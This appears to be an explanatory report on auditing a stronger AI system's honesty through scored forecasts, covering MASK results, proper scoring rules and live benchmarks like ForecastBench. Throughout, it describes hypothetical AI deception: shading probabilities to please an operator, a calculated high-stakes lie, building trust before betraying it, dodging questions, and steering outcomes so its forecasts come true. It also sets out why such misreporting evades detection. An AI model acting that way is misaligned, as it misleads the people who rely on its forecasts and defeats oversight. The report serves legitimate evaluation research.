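# Testing a stronger AI system's honesty by scoring its predictions against later events

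## What does it mean to check an AI's honesty against later events?

Forecasting offers a way to test whether an AI system reports what it believes, even when the system knows far more than its testers. The testers ask it for predictions, record them, and later compare them with what happened, as meteorologists have long done with weather forecasts. Interest in testing AI this way comes from a newer worry that a system's reasoning may become too complicated for any human to follow, in which case nobody could catch a false report by reading the analysis behind it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), leading models now invent fewer facts than they used to, but researchers have documented incidents of strategic dishonesty.

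Suppose that after weeks of heavy rain, officials must decide whether to evacuate the valley below a dam. An AI system that has processed every sensor reading, the maintenance records and the geological surveys predicts that the dam will hold. The officials' own engineers cannot follow the modelling behind this answer, but the officials can write down the forecast, "the dam will still be standing on 1 June". On that date the question resolves, meaning that an agreed procedure settles it as true or false, in this case by checking whether the dam is still standing.

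If the dam is standing, the officials know that the forecast was right, but one correct forecast is very little evidence about whether the system was honest.

### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

The standard definitions come from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*. They call an AI system honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if it asserts only what is true. A system that believes only what is true they call undeluded. For every statement S:

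- Honest: the system states S ⇒ the system believes S
- Undeluded: the system believes S ⇒ S is true
- Truthful: the system states S ⇒ S is true

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. A system that has no beliefs and never says anything trivially meets all three conditions, so Evans and colleagues also want a system to answer when people ask. In practice truthfulness comes in degrees, and "accuracy" here means how well a system's assertions match the facts.

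Honesty and accuracy can combine in four ways:

| | The system believes | It says | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | The dam will hold | "It will hold" | It holds |
| Honest and wrong | The dam will hold | "It will hold" | It gives way, through a fissure that no survey found |
| Dishonest and right | The dam will give way | "It will hold", because its operator rewards reassuring reports | The rain stops early and it holds |
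| Dishonest and wrong | The dam will give way | "It will hold", for the same reason | It gives way |

The officials see only the last two columns, so they can't tell a lie that happened to come true from an honest forecast that came true, or an honest mistake from a lie that proved false.

Most serious forecasts are probabilities, which makes them harder to check. If the system gives the dam a 90% chance of holding and the dam collapses, the forecast may still have been a good one. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. For example, nine in ten of the dams it rates at 90% should hold. Calibration is therefore defined only over many forecasts.

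Defining honesty as a match between assertion and belief is narrow, and some philosophers reject it. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) uses an old example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true and she believes it, but she had a date with him the night before. The paper counts an act as honest to the extent that it gives the other person objective reasons for trust, and Mary's answer fails that standard. The dam system could mislead in the same way by replying that all its sensors read normal while expecting a failure where there are no sensors. It is harder to mislead this way on forecast questions, because they ask for the probability of one specified event and an evasive truth does not count as an answer. There is therefore reason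 to think the narrow definition does less harm here than in ordinary conversation.

There is good evidence that real AI systems can know the truth and not tell it. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked language models neutrally worded factual questions several times and treated a stable answer as the model's belief. They then gave the model a reason to misstate the same fact, for instance in a press statement, and counted a lie whenever the statement contradicted the belief. None of the models whose results they show was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with holding correct beliefs and at −0.60 with honesty. Ren and colleagues call holding correct beliefs "accuracy", and Evans and colleagues would call it being undeluded.

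Those models date from early 2025. More recent scores on the same benchmark vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports scores of around 45% for several models and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b. A later experiment on the MASK design, summarised in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), also found that greater scale and capability did not guarantee more honesty. Developers can apparently do a lot to make a model honest, but greater skill does not by itself make it so. This is a problem for any test that measures skill and honesty together, as a forecasting record does.

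### Why *Truthful AI* asks for truth

Evans and colleagues argue that a standard for AI speech should demand truthfulness rather than honesty, mainly because beliefs are hard to observe. An evaluator can check a statement against the world without knowing what went on inside the system, but checking it against the system's beliefs requires a way to read them. A developer could escape an honesty standard by building a system too opaque for that. They also raise the problem of "strategic delusion". If training rewards a system both for honesty and for saying some useful falsehood, one way to satisfy both demands is to believe the falsehood, as a dam system would if it became sincerely optimistic under that pressure.

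Perfect truthfulness is out of reach, so one proposed standard is that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that strategic delusion is a problem only for the thin definition of honesty, because an agent that takes a pill to acquire a convenient belief, and then asserts it sincerely, has still carried out a dishonest plan. This seems right, but it does not help an evaluator who cannot tell that the agent acquired the belief deliberately.

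Determining what a model believes is still difficult, as it was in 2021. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why it is hard to label apparent lies. A prompt meant to tempt a model into lying may instead change what it believes, or the model may be playing a character, which they illustrate with an example from MASK. MASK is also limited because it treats the answer to a neutral question as the model's belief, so a system that misreported its beliefs even when asked neutrally would pass.

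Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define honesty differently in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Its answers are determined by its prior assumptions, model class and data, and not by any preference about the effects of those answers. They hope to achieve this by never rewarding a predictor in training for what its predictions bring about. An honest predictor can still be wrong, since its data may be poor, but it cannot give the officials a different probability because of what they would do with it.

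The emphasis has moved from whether a statement matches a belief to what produced the statement. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues object to the word "honesty" here. Bengio and colleagues want a predictor with no agency, and on the trust-based account such a predictor can be reliable, like a calculator, but neither honest nor dishonest. A record of scored forecasts measures reliability directly, while honesty, in either sense, has to be inferred.

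### Checking against the world and checking against itself

Research on human judgment has long used two kinds of criteria, coherence and correspondence. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, credits the psychologist Kenneth Hammond with pressing for equal recognition of both. Coherence criteria test whether judgments obey logic or some other formal model, and correspondence criteria test whether they fit empirical events. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, make the same distinction. Comparing the dam forecast with the state of the dam on 1 June is a correspondence test, whereas a consistency test compares the system's statements only with one another.

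Consistency tests don't require waiting for an outcome. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out that if a system gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader could bet against both forecasts and profit whatever happened. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level. They rotated or mirrored positions in ways that could not affect the game, and in rare cases the engine's estimate of a player's winning chances moved by up to 69%. Even a novice can recognise such an inconsistency as an error. However, it shows only that at least one of the answers is wrong, not which one.

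Consistency checks are limited as a test of honesty because a false story can be consistent. A system that wants the officials to stay calm can say that the dam will hold, that the valley will stay dry and that the road below will stay open. These claims fit together even if the dam is going to fail. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might one day expose lies, on the assumption that consistent answers come more easily to someone telling the truth. That is plausible for people, who forget what they have said, but less obvious for a system that can work out the implications of its story faster than anyone can question it. Such a system would find it harder to hide a false prediction once the dam had failed.

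### Why the judge can be weaker than the system

Evans and colleagues want evaluators to understand any important topic at least as well as the system they are evaluating. Otherwise the evaluators must either penalise claims they cannot verify, and lose the benefit of the system's better understanding, or accept them, and leave the system free to lie. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a case that softens this requirement. Scientists can check one of its predictions with a laboratory experiment, without retracing how AlphaFold reached it. Similarly, Fluri and colleagues note that people can easily see which chess engine won a game even though they cannot judge its individual moves. Judging a forecast requires wording a question clearly and recognising the outcome, and the officials can do both.

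Judging the system's explanation demands much more of people than checking its prediction against later events. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports experiments in which GPT-5.4 mini wrote 96 wrong and 84 right answers to questions about images, with explanations. Other AI models then judged the answers. Plausible explanations of wrong answers misled these judges even though they could see the images. A judge who knows less than the author of an explanation is poorly placed to notice the faulty step.

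Access to the system's written reasoning may not help either. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. In a task about software security flaws, internal measurements gave evidence that the models represented the relevant information. But a monitor given the reference answer did no better than always guessing the more common label.

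### From a good record to an honest system

The officials would like to reason roughly as follows. The system's forecasts have come true about as often as it said they would, and they would have come true less often if it had been misreporting its beliefs. It has therefore been reporting its beliefs, and it will continue to do so, including on questions that nobody can check.

True answers can be evidence of honesty. Evans and colleagues remark that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest, presumably because a system that spoke against its own beliefs would need constant luck to stay right. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable given what it believes. In suitable environments, and for questions the system is in a position to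 answer correctly, its honest answers are exactly the true ones once it is capable enough. Outside these conditions, inferring honesty from true answers depends on four assumptions.

Checking a system's honesty against later events requires enough resolved questions. Suppose the system correctly believes that each of 100 similar dams has a 1 in 100 chance of failing this year, but reports 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 dams survive is about 37%. If the reported figure were correct, that chance would be about 90%. A year without a collapse therefore barely distinguishes the honest figure from one ten times too low. With 1,000 dams, a 1 in 100 risk would leave less than a 1 in 20,000 chance that all survive, so a year without a collapse would be strong evidence that the risk is lower. This evidence builds up most slowly for rare disasters, which are also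 where officials most want honesty.

To judge a system's honesty from its record, the judge needs to know roughly how good the system is. A middling record could come from an honest system of middling ability or from a better system that misreports some of its beliefs. Measuring calibration does not distinguish the two. Evans and colleagues imagine a system that gives 90% to each of ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false. Its calibration is perfect, but it may have picked the false statement in order to deceive. They compare it to a person who wins trust by being scrupulously truthful, except for one high-stakes lie. A judge would notice the problem only by knowing that the system could tell the false statement from the true ones. Judges usually lack that knowledge about a system more capable than themselves, though they can get some idea of it from how other systems do on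 the same questions.

The most important assumption is that the system behaves the same way where nobody checks, because the officials don't need a test for questions whose answers they will soon learn anyway. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI trained to label computer code as correct or faulty, with an engineer's verdicts as feedback. Even if every verdict in training is right, the AI may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of reporting whether the code is correct. The two habits give identical answers until the AI meets a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not favor one equally capable system over another, and the evaluator would err somewhere outside the training cases, then perfect feedback in training cannot rule out that the AI has learned to predict the evaluator. Their theorem is about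 training, but a scorekeeper who sees only answers to checkable questions faces the same ambiguity.

The gap can also be deliberate. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe "Malevolent Melanie", who plans to steal her victim's money and is helpful and cooperative until she wins his trust, so her record is excellent up to the theft.

*Checking forecasts against later events assumes that neither the forecast nor the forecaster affects the outcome.* If the system warns that the dam will probably fail, the officials may open the spillways and prevent the failure. The forecast then counts as a miss, even though it was honest and useful. A more troubling case is a system that controls the spillway gates, because it can make its own forecasts come true, whether it predicts a safe season or a flood. Bengio and colleagues distinguish honestly predicting the consequences of actions from making predictions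 in order to influence outcomes, but both appear in the officials' records as forecasts that came true.

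## Why does scoring a forecast reward an honest report?

The officials at the dam have to score forecasts against outcomes, and some natural scoring methods reward exaggeration. Suppose they penalise the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the dam holds and 0 if it fails. A system that believes the dam has a 70% chance of holding expects an average penalty of 0.42 if it reports 70%, but only 0.30 if it reports 100%. Counting right and wrong calls is not much better, because reports of 51% and 99% count as the same call, and the system gains nothing by reporting its real belief instead of either.

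In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that schemes for scoring weather forecasts gave forecasters a reason to engage in "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to work out the weather. He proposed scoring each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

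### Two scores and a proof

Write *p* for the reported probability and *x* for the outcome (1 or 0). The two most common scores are both penalties, so lower is better:

- Brier score: (*p* − *x*)²
- Logarithmic score: −ln *p* if the event happens, −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not

Brier's original version adds the squared distances for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the logarithmic score to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

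Now let *q* be the probability that the forecaster really believes. By its own lights the event happens with probability *q*, so its expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster's choice of *p* does not affect *q*(1 − *q*). The other term is a square and is zero only when *p* = *q*, so the honest report is the single best one. Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper. Counting right and wrong calls is proper but not strictly proper, and the plain distance is not proper.

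For the dam system with its belief of 0.7, the Brier score works out as follows.

| | Chance, as the system sees it | Penalty for reporting 0.7 | Penalty for reporting 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dam holds | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| The dam fails | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Expected penalty | | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Reporting 90% when the system believes 70% worsens its score by (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 on average. On any one question, though, the exaggerated report will probably score better than the honest one. The system thinks the dam is 70% likely to hold, and if it does, the exaggerated report scores better by 0.08. The honest report does better on average only because the exaggerated one scores worse by four times as much, 0.32, if the dam fails.

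Gneiting and Raftery credit John McCarthy (1956) and Leonard Savage (1971) with a more general explanation of why such rules work. It is easiest to state with scores as rewards, so the Brier score gets a minus sign here. An honest forecaster's expected reward, plotted against its belief *q*, is then −*q*(1 − *q*), a bowl-shaped curve that is lowest at 0.5. If a forecaster reports 0.9, its expected reward lies on the straight line that touches the curve at 0.9, at the point given by its true belief. If that belief is 0.7, the expected reward is −0.25, while an honest report would earn −0.21 on average. A misreport always lowers the expected reward, because the curve lies above each of its tangent lines everywhere except the point where they touch. Every strictly proper rule comes from some bowl-shaped curve of this kind, and every such curve gives a strictly proper rule. *Proper scoring rules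 for estimation* (2025) describes Savage's paper as using proper scores as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

### How many questions it takes to notice a lie

Reporting 0.9 when the honest report is 0.7 raises the expected penalty by 0.04, which is small compared with the effect of luck on any one question. Suppose the system does this on every question and the judge knows that the honest report is always 0.7, which is an unrealistic advantage. For each question, the judge subtracts the penalty for 0.7 from the penalty for 0.9. The difference is −0.08 if the event happens and +0.32 if it doesn't, with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of about 0.183. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error, which is the typical random error in the average, is 0.183/√*n*, so the mean difference reaches two standard errors at *n* = 84. Over only ten questions, the exaggerated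 reports score better than the honest ones about 15% of the time and tie with them another 23%.

The judge needs 16*q*(1 − *q*)/*d*² questions for a report that is off by *d*, so halving *d* quadruples the number of questions. If the system says 0.75 instead of 0.7, the judge needs about 1,340.

Two standard errors is also a lenient target, because chance will make the observed gap smaller than that about half the time. A more common standard requires an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm, which raises the two figures to about 130 and 2,080. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses this standard to plan a platform where AI agents forecast questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. Each agent's Brier score is compared with that of the market price. If outcomes are close to even and an agent typically differs from the market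 by 15 percentage points, detecting an advantage of 0.05 takes 56 predictions, 0.02 takes 348, and 0.01 takes 1,392. In a simulated season of about 350 predictions per agent, three agents that based their forecasts on the true probabilities rather than on the market price beat the market by only 0.003 to 0.005, and none of these leads was statistically significant.

The market price stands in here for the report an honest forecaster would have given, which a real judge doesn't have. Any stand-in adds noise, because it will be too high on some questions and too low on others. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 1,501 resolved Polymarket questions. Their Brier scores differed by 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.017. The interval extends 0.008 on either side of the estimate, about three times the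 0.0025 that reporting 0.75 instead of an honest 0.7 adds to the expected Brier score. A judge who used one of these models as the benchmark for another would miss a misreport of that size.

All these figures apply only if the questions are independent. A hundred dams in one river basin are exposed to the same weather during one wet season, so their outcomes provide much less information than those of a hundred unrelated events.

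Dishonest forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to detect. Suppose, as before, that each dam has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the system reports 1 in 1,000. That tenfold understatement worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.000081, and detecting it by the two-standard-error test takes almost 2,000 dams. The logarithmic score needs about 1,070, because it penalizes misplaced confidence more heavily. (When the system believes 0.7 but reports 0.9, the logarithmic score needs about 65 questions and the Brier score 84.) Gneiting and Raftery, building on work by the statistician Mark Schervish, explain the difference in terms of the threshold probability at which each user of a forecast would find it worth acting. The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight, while the logarithmic score gives far more weight to those near 0 and 1. Officials who would evacuate a valley over a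 1% risk have a threshold near 0, so the logarithmic score suits them better. But if the system reports 0% for an event that then happens, the penalty is infinite, and the average stays infinite however good the later forecasts are.

### What a Brier score is made of

An average score by itself does not tell the judge what went wrong. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Put all the forecasts of 10% in one group, all the forecasts of 20% in another, and so on. Then

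Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

- Calibration error is the squared gap between the probability stated in a group and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts.
- Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, averaged in the same way. It is large when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones.
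- Base uncertainty is *o*(1 − *o*), where *o* is the overall share of events that happened. It depends on the questions and not on the forecaster.

Murphy's own names for calibration error and discrimination were "reliability" and "resolution". His "resolution" has nothing to do with the settling of a question.

Suppose 100 dams are due for inspection and half of them will pass. A system correctly estimates that 50 of them have a 90% chance of passing and the other 50 have a 10% chance. If it reports these estimates and the inspections go as expected, its calibration error is 0, its discrimination is 0.16 and the base uncertainty is 0.25, for a score of 0.09. If it exaggerates to 100% and 0%, its calibration error rises to 0.01 and its score to 0.10. If it reports 50% for every dam, its calibration error stays at 0, but its discrimination drops to 0 and its score rises to 0.25.

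A judge can detect exaggeration by measuring calibration error, which requires no knowledge of dams. Reporting 50% every time reduces only discrimination, the degree to which forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, so the judge can't tell whether the system is hiding what it knows or doesn't know. Some strategies can even pass calibration tests without any knowledge of the subject.

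In 1950, Brier gave an example of miscalibration from a series of 85 rain forecasts. It rained after only about half of those that put the chance at 80% or more. He concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale, but warned that good agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies would not be enough to make forecasts useful. The most useful forecasts give probabilities near 0 or 1.

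For a modern case, Li, Li and Cong break down the score of Claude Opus on questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, which the model answered without any search tools:

0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193

A forecaster that gave every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes, would have scored 0.215. The model improved on that by 0.022. Its calibration error was small, so it could improve mostly through better discrimination, which means telling likely events from unlikely ones. On questions that had resolved by the end of 2024, which its training data could have covered, its discrimination was better (0.048) and its calibration was worse (0.023).

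*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition from the Brier score to proper scores in general and shows that a better-informed forecaster scores better through the discrimination term.

Base uncertainty is also a reason not to compare scores from different sets of questions. A forecaster who always gives the overall share scores 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.09 when one in ten does, with no skill in either case. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, tests changes to its systems by comparing them question by question, on the grounds that a single system's Brier score mostly reflects how hard the questions were.

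### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the forecaster optimises only its expected score. Suppose the dam's operator also rewards reassuring reports, at a rate of *b* per unit of stated probability. The system now minimises (*p* − *q*)² − *bp*, and its best report is *q* + *b*/2. With *b* = 0.4, a system that believes the probability is 0.7 will report 0.9, because this worsens its expected score by 0.04 but increases its reward from the operator by 0.08.

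Even a very small *b* moves the report a little, because the squared penalty is almost flat close to the truth (shading by one percentage point adds only 0.0001 to the expected penalty), so some amount of shading always benefits the forecaster. Proper scoring therefore only limits how far a forecaster with an outside interest strays from the truth, and the limit is tighter when the score matters more to the forecaster. This is a serious weakness for forecasts of rare disasters such as the 1 in 1,000 dam failures, where misstating the risk tenfold can add less than 0.0001 to the expected penalty.

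Whether a score rewards honesty also depends on how it is turned into a reward. In a contest where only first place counts, a forecaster that gives an event a 70% chance and faces one honest rival on one question does best to exaggerate, since that wins 70% of the time. A risk-averse person paid according to the score will instead shade reports towards 50%, because this narrows the range of possible payments. Judges can also make a proper score improper by accident. Meteorologists often convert a score into a "skill score", the fraction of the possible improvement over a reference forecast that the forecaster achieved. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying score is. For the Brier skill score, however, Murphy had shown that the gain from hedging becomes negligible over many independent forecasts. Foresight Arena avoids the problem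 by subtracting the market's score without dividing.

The outcome must also be recorded correctly. Suppose inspectors record one failed dam in five as sound. A system that believes a dam has a 0.7 chance of holding should then report 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, the chance that the record will read "held". The score rewards the system for reporting its belief about what the record will contain, which equals its belief about the dam only if the record is accurate.

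Lastly, the proof treats *q* as fixed while *p* varies, which is wrong if announcing a forecast changes the probability of the event.

### Training on the score and auditing with it

The same scoring formula can be used to build a forecaster or to test one. Gneiting and Raftery discuss using it both to elicit a person's beliefs and to fit a statistical model. To fit a model, a developer adjusts its parameters until its average score on past data is as good as possible. If the model can express the true probabilities, the fitted parameters approach the true ones with enough data. This works even if the model has no preference about its score, because the fitting procedure keeps whichever parameters score well.

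In an audit, the system already exists, and its developers may have trained it for something else, such as pleasing customers. Recording its scores does not change the system. If it is indifferent to them, the theorem gives no reason to expect honest reports. The officials can attach consequences to the scores, for instance by relying only on systems that score well, but the system then weighs its score against its other interests, and the *b*/2 calculation applies again.

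An audit measures honesty and skill together. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* presents this as an advantage for someone hiring an expert: strictly proper scores reward expertise as well as honest reporting, so they can also be used to pay the expert to gather information. In a test of honesty, however, greater knowledge can hide a lie. Suppose that half the dams in a region have a 90% chance of holding and half have a 50% chance. An honest system that cannot tell them apart says 70% for all of them and expects a score of 0.21. A system that can tell them apart and reports honestly expects 0.17. If this better-informed system lies by adding ten percentage points to every forecast, it expects 0.18, which is still better than the honest but less informed system's score.

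### Keeping a record that means something

This arithmetic assumes that the judge sees every forecast. A forecaster who shows each judge only correct forecasts can seem skilled without being so, as in an old swindle. A stockbroker writes to 1,024 strangers, telling half of them that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall. He then writes only to those who received the correct tip, splitting them in half the same way. After ten rounds, one person has received ten correct tips in a row and is ready to pay for an eleventh.

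Ellenberg, in *Betting On Math*, calls this the parable of the Baltimore stockbroker and says he found no evidence that anyone had really done it. The closest case he found was a 2008 television programme in which the British magician Derren Brown sent horse-racing tips to thousands of people. One woman received five correct tips for five races, according to the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *How Not to Be Wrong*. Ellenberg considers the mutual fund industry the real-life version. Companies often start many funds privately, open the successful ones to the public and quietly close the rest. Once public, the surviving funds return about as much as the median fund.

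A developer who tests many versions of an AI system can find one with a perfect forecasting record by luck. The developer can run 1,024 versions of a model, or one model with 1,024 different prompts. If each version guesses ten even-odds questions at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets all ten right. The developer might then show that version to a regulator, sincerely believing it to be the best.

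Time stamps alone do not prevent this. During the 2014 football World Cup final, a Twitter account that claimed to prove corruption in FIFA, the sport's governing body, appeared to have predicted Germany's 1–0 win in extra time and a goal by Mario Götze. Sports Illustrated's *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (2014) explained that someone can fake this by posting every possible outcome from a locked account, deleting the wrong ones and then unlocking the account. Someone had taken a screenshot of the account before the failed predictions disappeared. The remaining tweets had genuine time stamps from before the match, as International Business Times' *'FIFA Corruption' Twitter Account, Predictions Are Fake, Screenshots Reveal* noted. Lumley (2014), in *Multiple testing, evidence, and football*, pointed out that Twitter can prove that someone made a prediction,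 but not that they didn't also make a different one. He allowed an exception for a single prediction of something massively improbable, such as Germany's 7–1 win over Brazil in the semi-final.

A sound record therefore needs several safeguards. The first is a seal that keeps forecasters from rewriting their predictions after the event or copying one another before the deadline. Foresight Arena has each agent combine its predictions with a long random number and publish a "hash" of the two, a short fingerprint from which nobody can work out the contents. After the deadline the agent reveals the predictions and the random number, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check that nothing has changed. Without the random number, a rival could recover a forecast on a single question by trying all 10,001 values that the platform allows.

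The stockbroker could have sealed every letter, so the judge also needs a complete register, with one forecast per forecaster per question and no deletions. Foresight Arena accepts one sealed entry per agent per round, but anyone can register an agent for free, so one developer could still enter a hundred agents and advertise the best. The failures would remain on the public record, but to interpret the winner's score, a judge needs to know how many of the other agents belonged to the same developer.

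The judge should also choose the questions. A system that gives an uninformative 50% on ten real questions scores 0.25. If it can add 90 questions of its own with obvious answers, its average improves to 0.025. ForecastBench, a public benchmark, prevents this by setting the questions itself and giving every entrant the same set. The questions have no known answer at the time of submission (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025, *ForecastBench*), and entrants must answer by a fixed deadline (Forecasting Research Institute, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*).

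Abstentions have to count toward the score for a similar reason. If the system that can tell the 90% dams from the 50% dams answers only about the 90% dams, its expected score improves from 0.17 to 0.09, although it has told the officials less. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's data, the benchmark requires models to answer 95% of the questions before they can appear on its leaderboard and fills in each missing forecast as 50%. Filling in 50% removes the incentive to skip a question, because skipping then scores the same as reporting 50%, which under a proper score never beats the honest report in expectation.

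Li, Li and Cong argue against filling gaps in this way when comparing models. In their data, one Claude model gave no usable answer to almost a quarter of the recent questions. They note that such failures are not random and that any filler value would bias the comparison, so they compare two models only on questions that both answered. This is a reasonable way to measure skill if the gaps are technical accidents. The judge in a test of honesty can't assume that they are, because a system could avoid giving an honest but unwelcome forecast by returning an unreadable answer.

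## What have live tests of AI forecasters shown?

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were roughly as accurate as the best human ones, at least on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Most of the evidence comes from two series of live tests, in which people and AI systems forecast events that have not happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one, ForecastBench, and the online forecasting platform Metaculus runs the other. Both organisations set out to measure skill, but their results also matter for honesty, because a judge who suspects a system of misreporting needs some idea of what an honest report would have scored.

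### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Every two weeks the institute gives its entrants 500 yes-or-no questions. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025), half are "dataset questions", which software generates from public data series. One from September 2025 was whether riots in the Philippines would become more frequent than their average over the past year. The other half are "market questions", which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Entrants to the main leaderboard also receive a recent market forecast for each market question.

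Entrants who join at different times answer different questions, so the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the raw Brier score. For a market question, the difficulty is the market's own Brier score. If the market scored 0.30 and a forecaster scored 0.25, the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.05. A forecaster who scored 0.06 on an easy question where the market scored 0.04 gets +0.02, which is worse because lower scores are better. Dataset questions have no market, so the institute fits a statistical model that estimates question difficulty and forecaster skill together, then shifts the results back to the usual Brier scale.

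The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, that forecast had an adjusted score of 0.081, and the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. GPT-4, released almost two years before GPT-4.5, had 0.131. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year. A linear extrapolation of the data showed models matching superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

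Outside teams soon narrowed the gap. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds put it at 0.017 in early 2026, with entries from xAI and the company Cassi tied for second place. xAI gave a preview of its Grok 4.20 model search tools and averaged eight of its forecasts. Cassi built a longer pipeline that breaks each question into sub-questions, retrieves news and combines the forecasts of several models.

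In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

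A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The human data are also limited. The institute had last polled superforecasters in July 2024, and it warned that its extrapolation from those forecasts grows less reliable over time. GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with them, so it could be compared with them only through other models. According to *The copier line*, 39 superforecasters took part, on a single day, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. On those 57 they beat the market by 0.017, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on its own questions, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.040. The two intervals overlap almost entirely, so the data cannot show which of the two is better. The institute planned to poll superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

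### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has people forecast in the same season as the bots, so its human benchmark doesn't go out of date. According to Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 questions in its spring 2026 tournament, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It then formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals did not answer, because picking the top ten on the 99 shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on those questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

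The head-to-head score on such a question is 100 times the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The intervals below come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the latest score comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

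| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not given (p = 0.935) |

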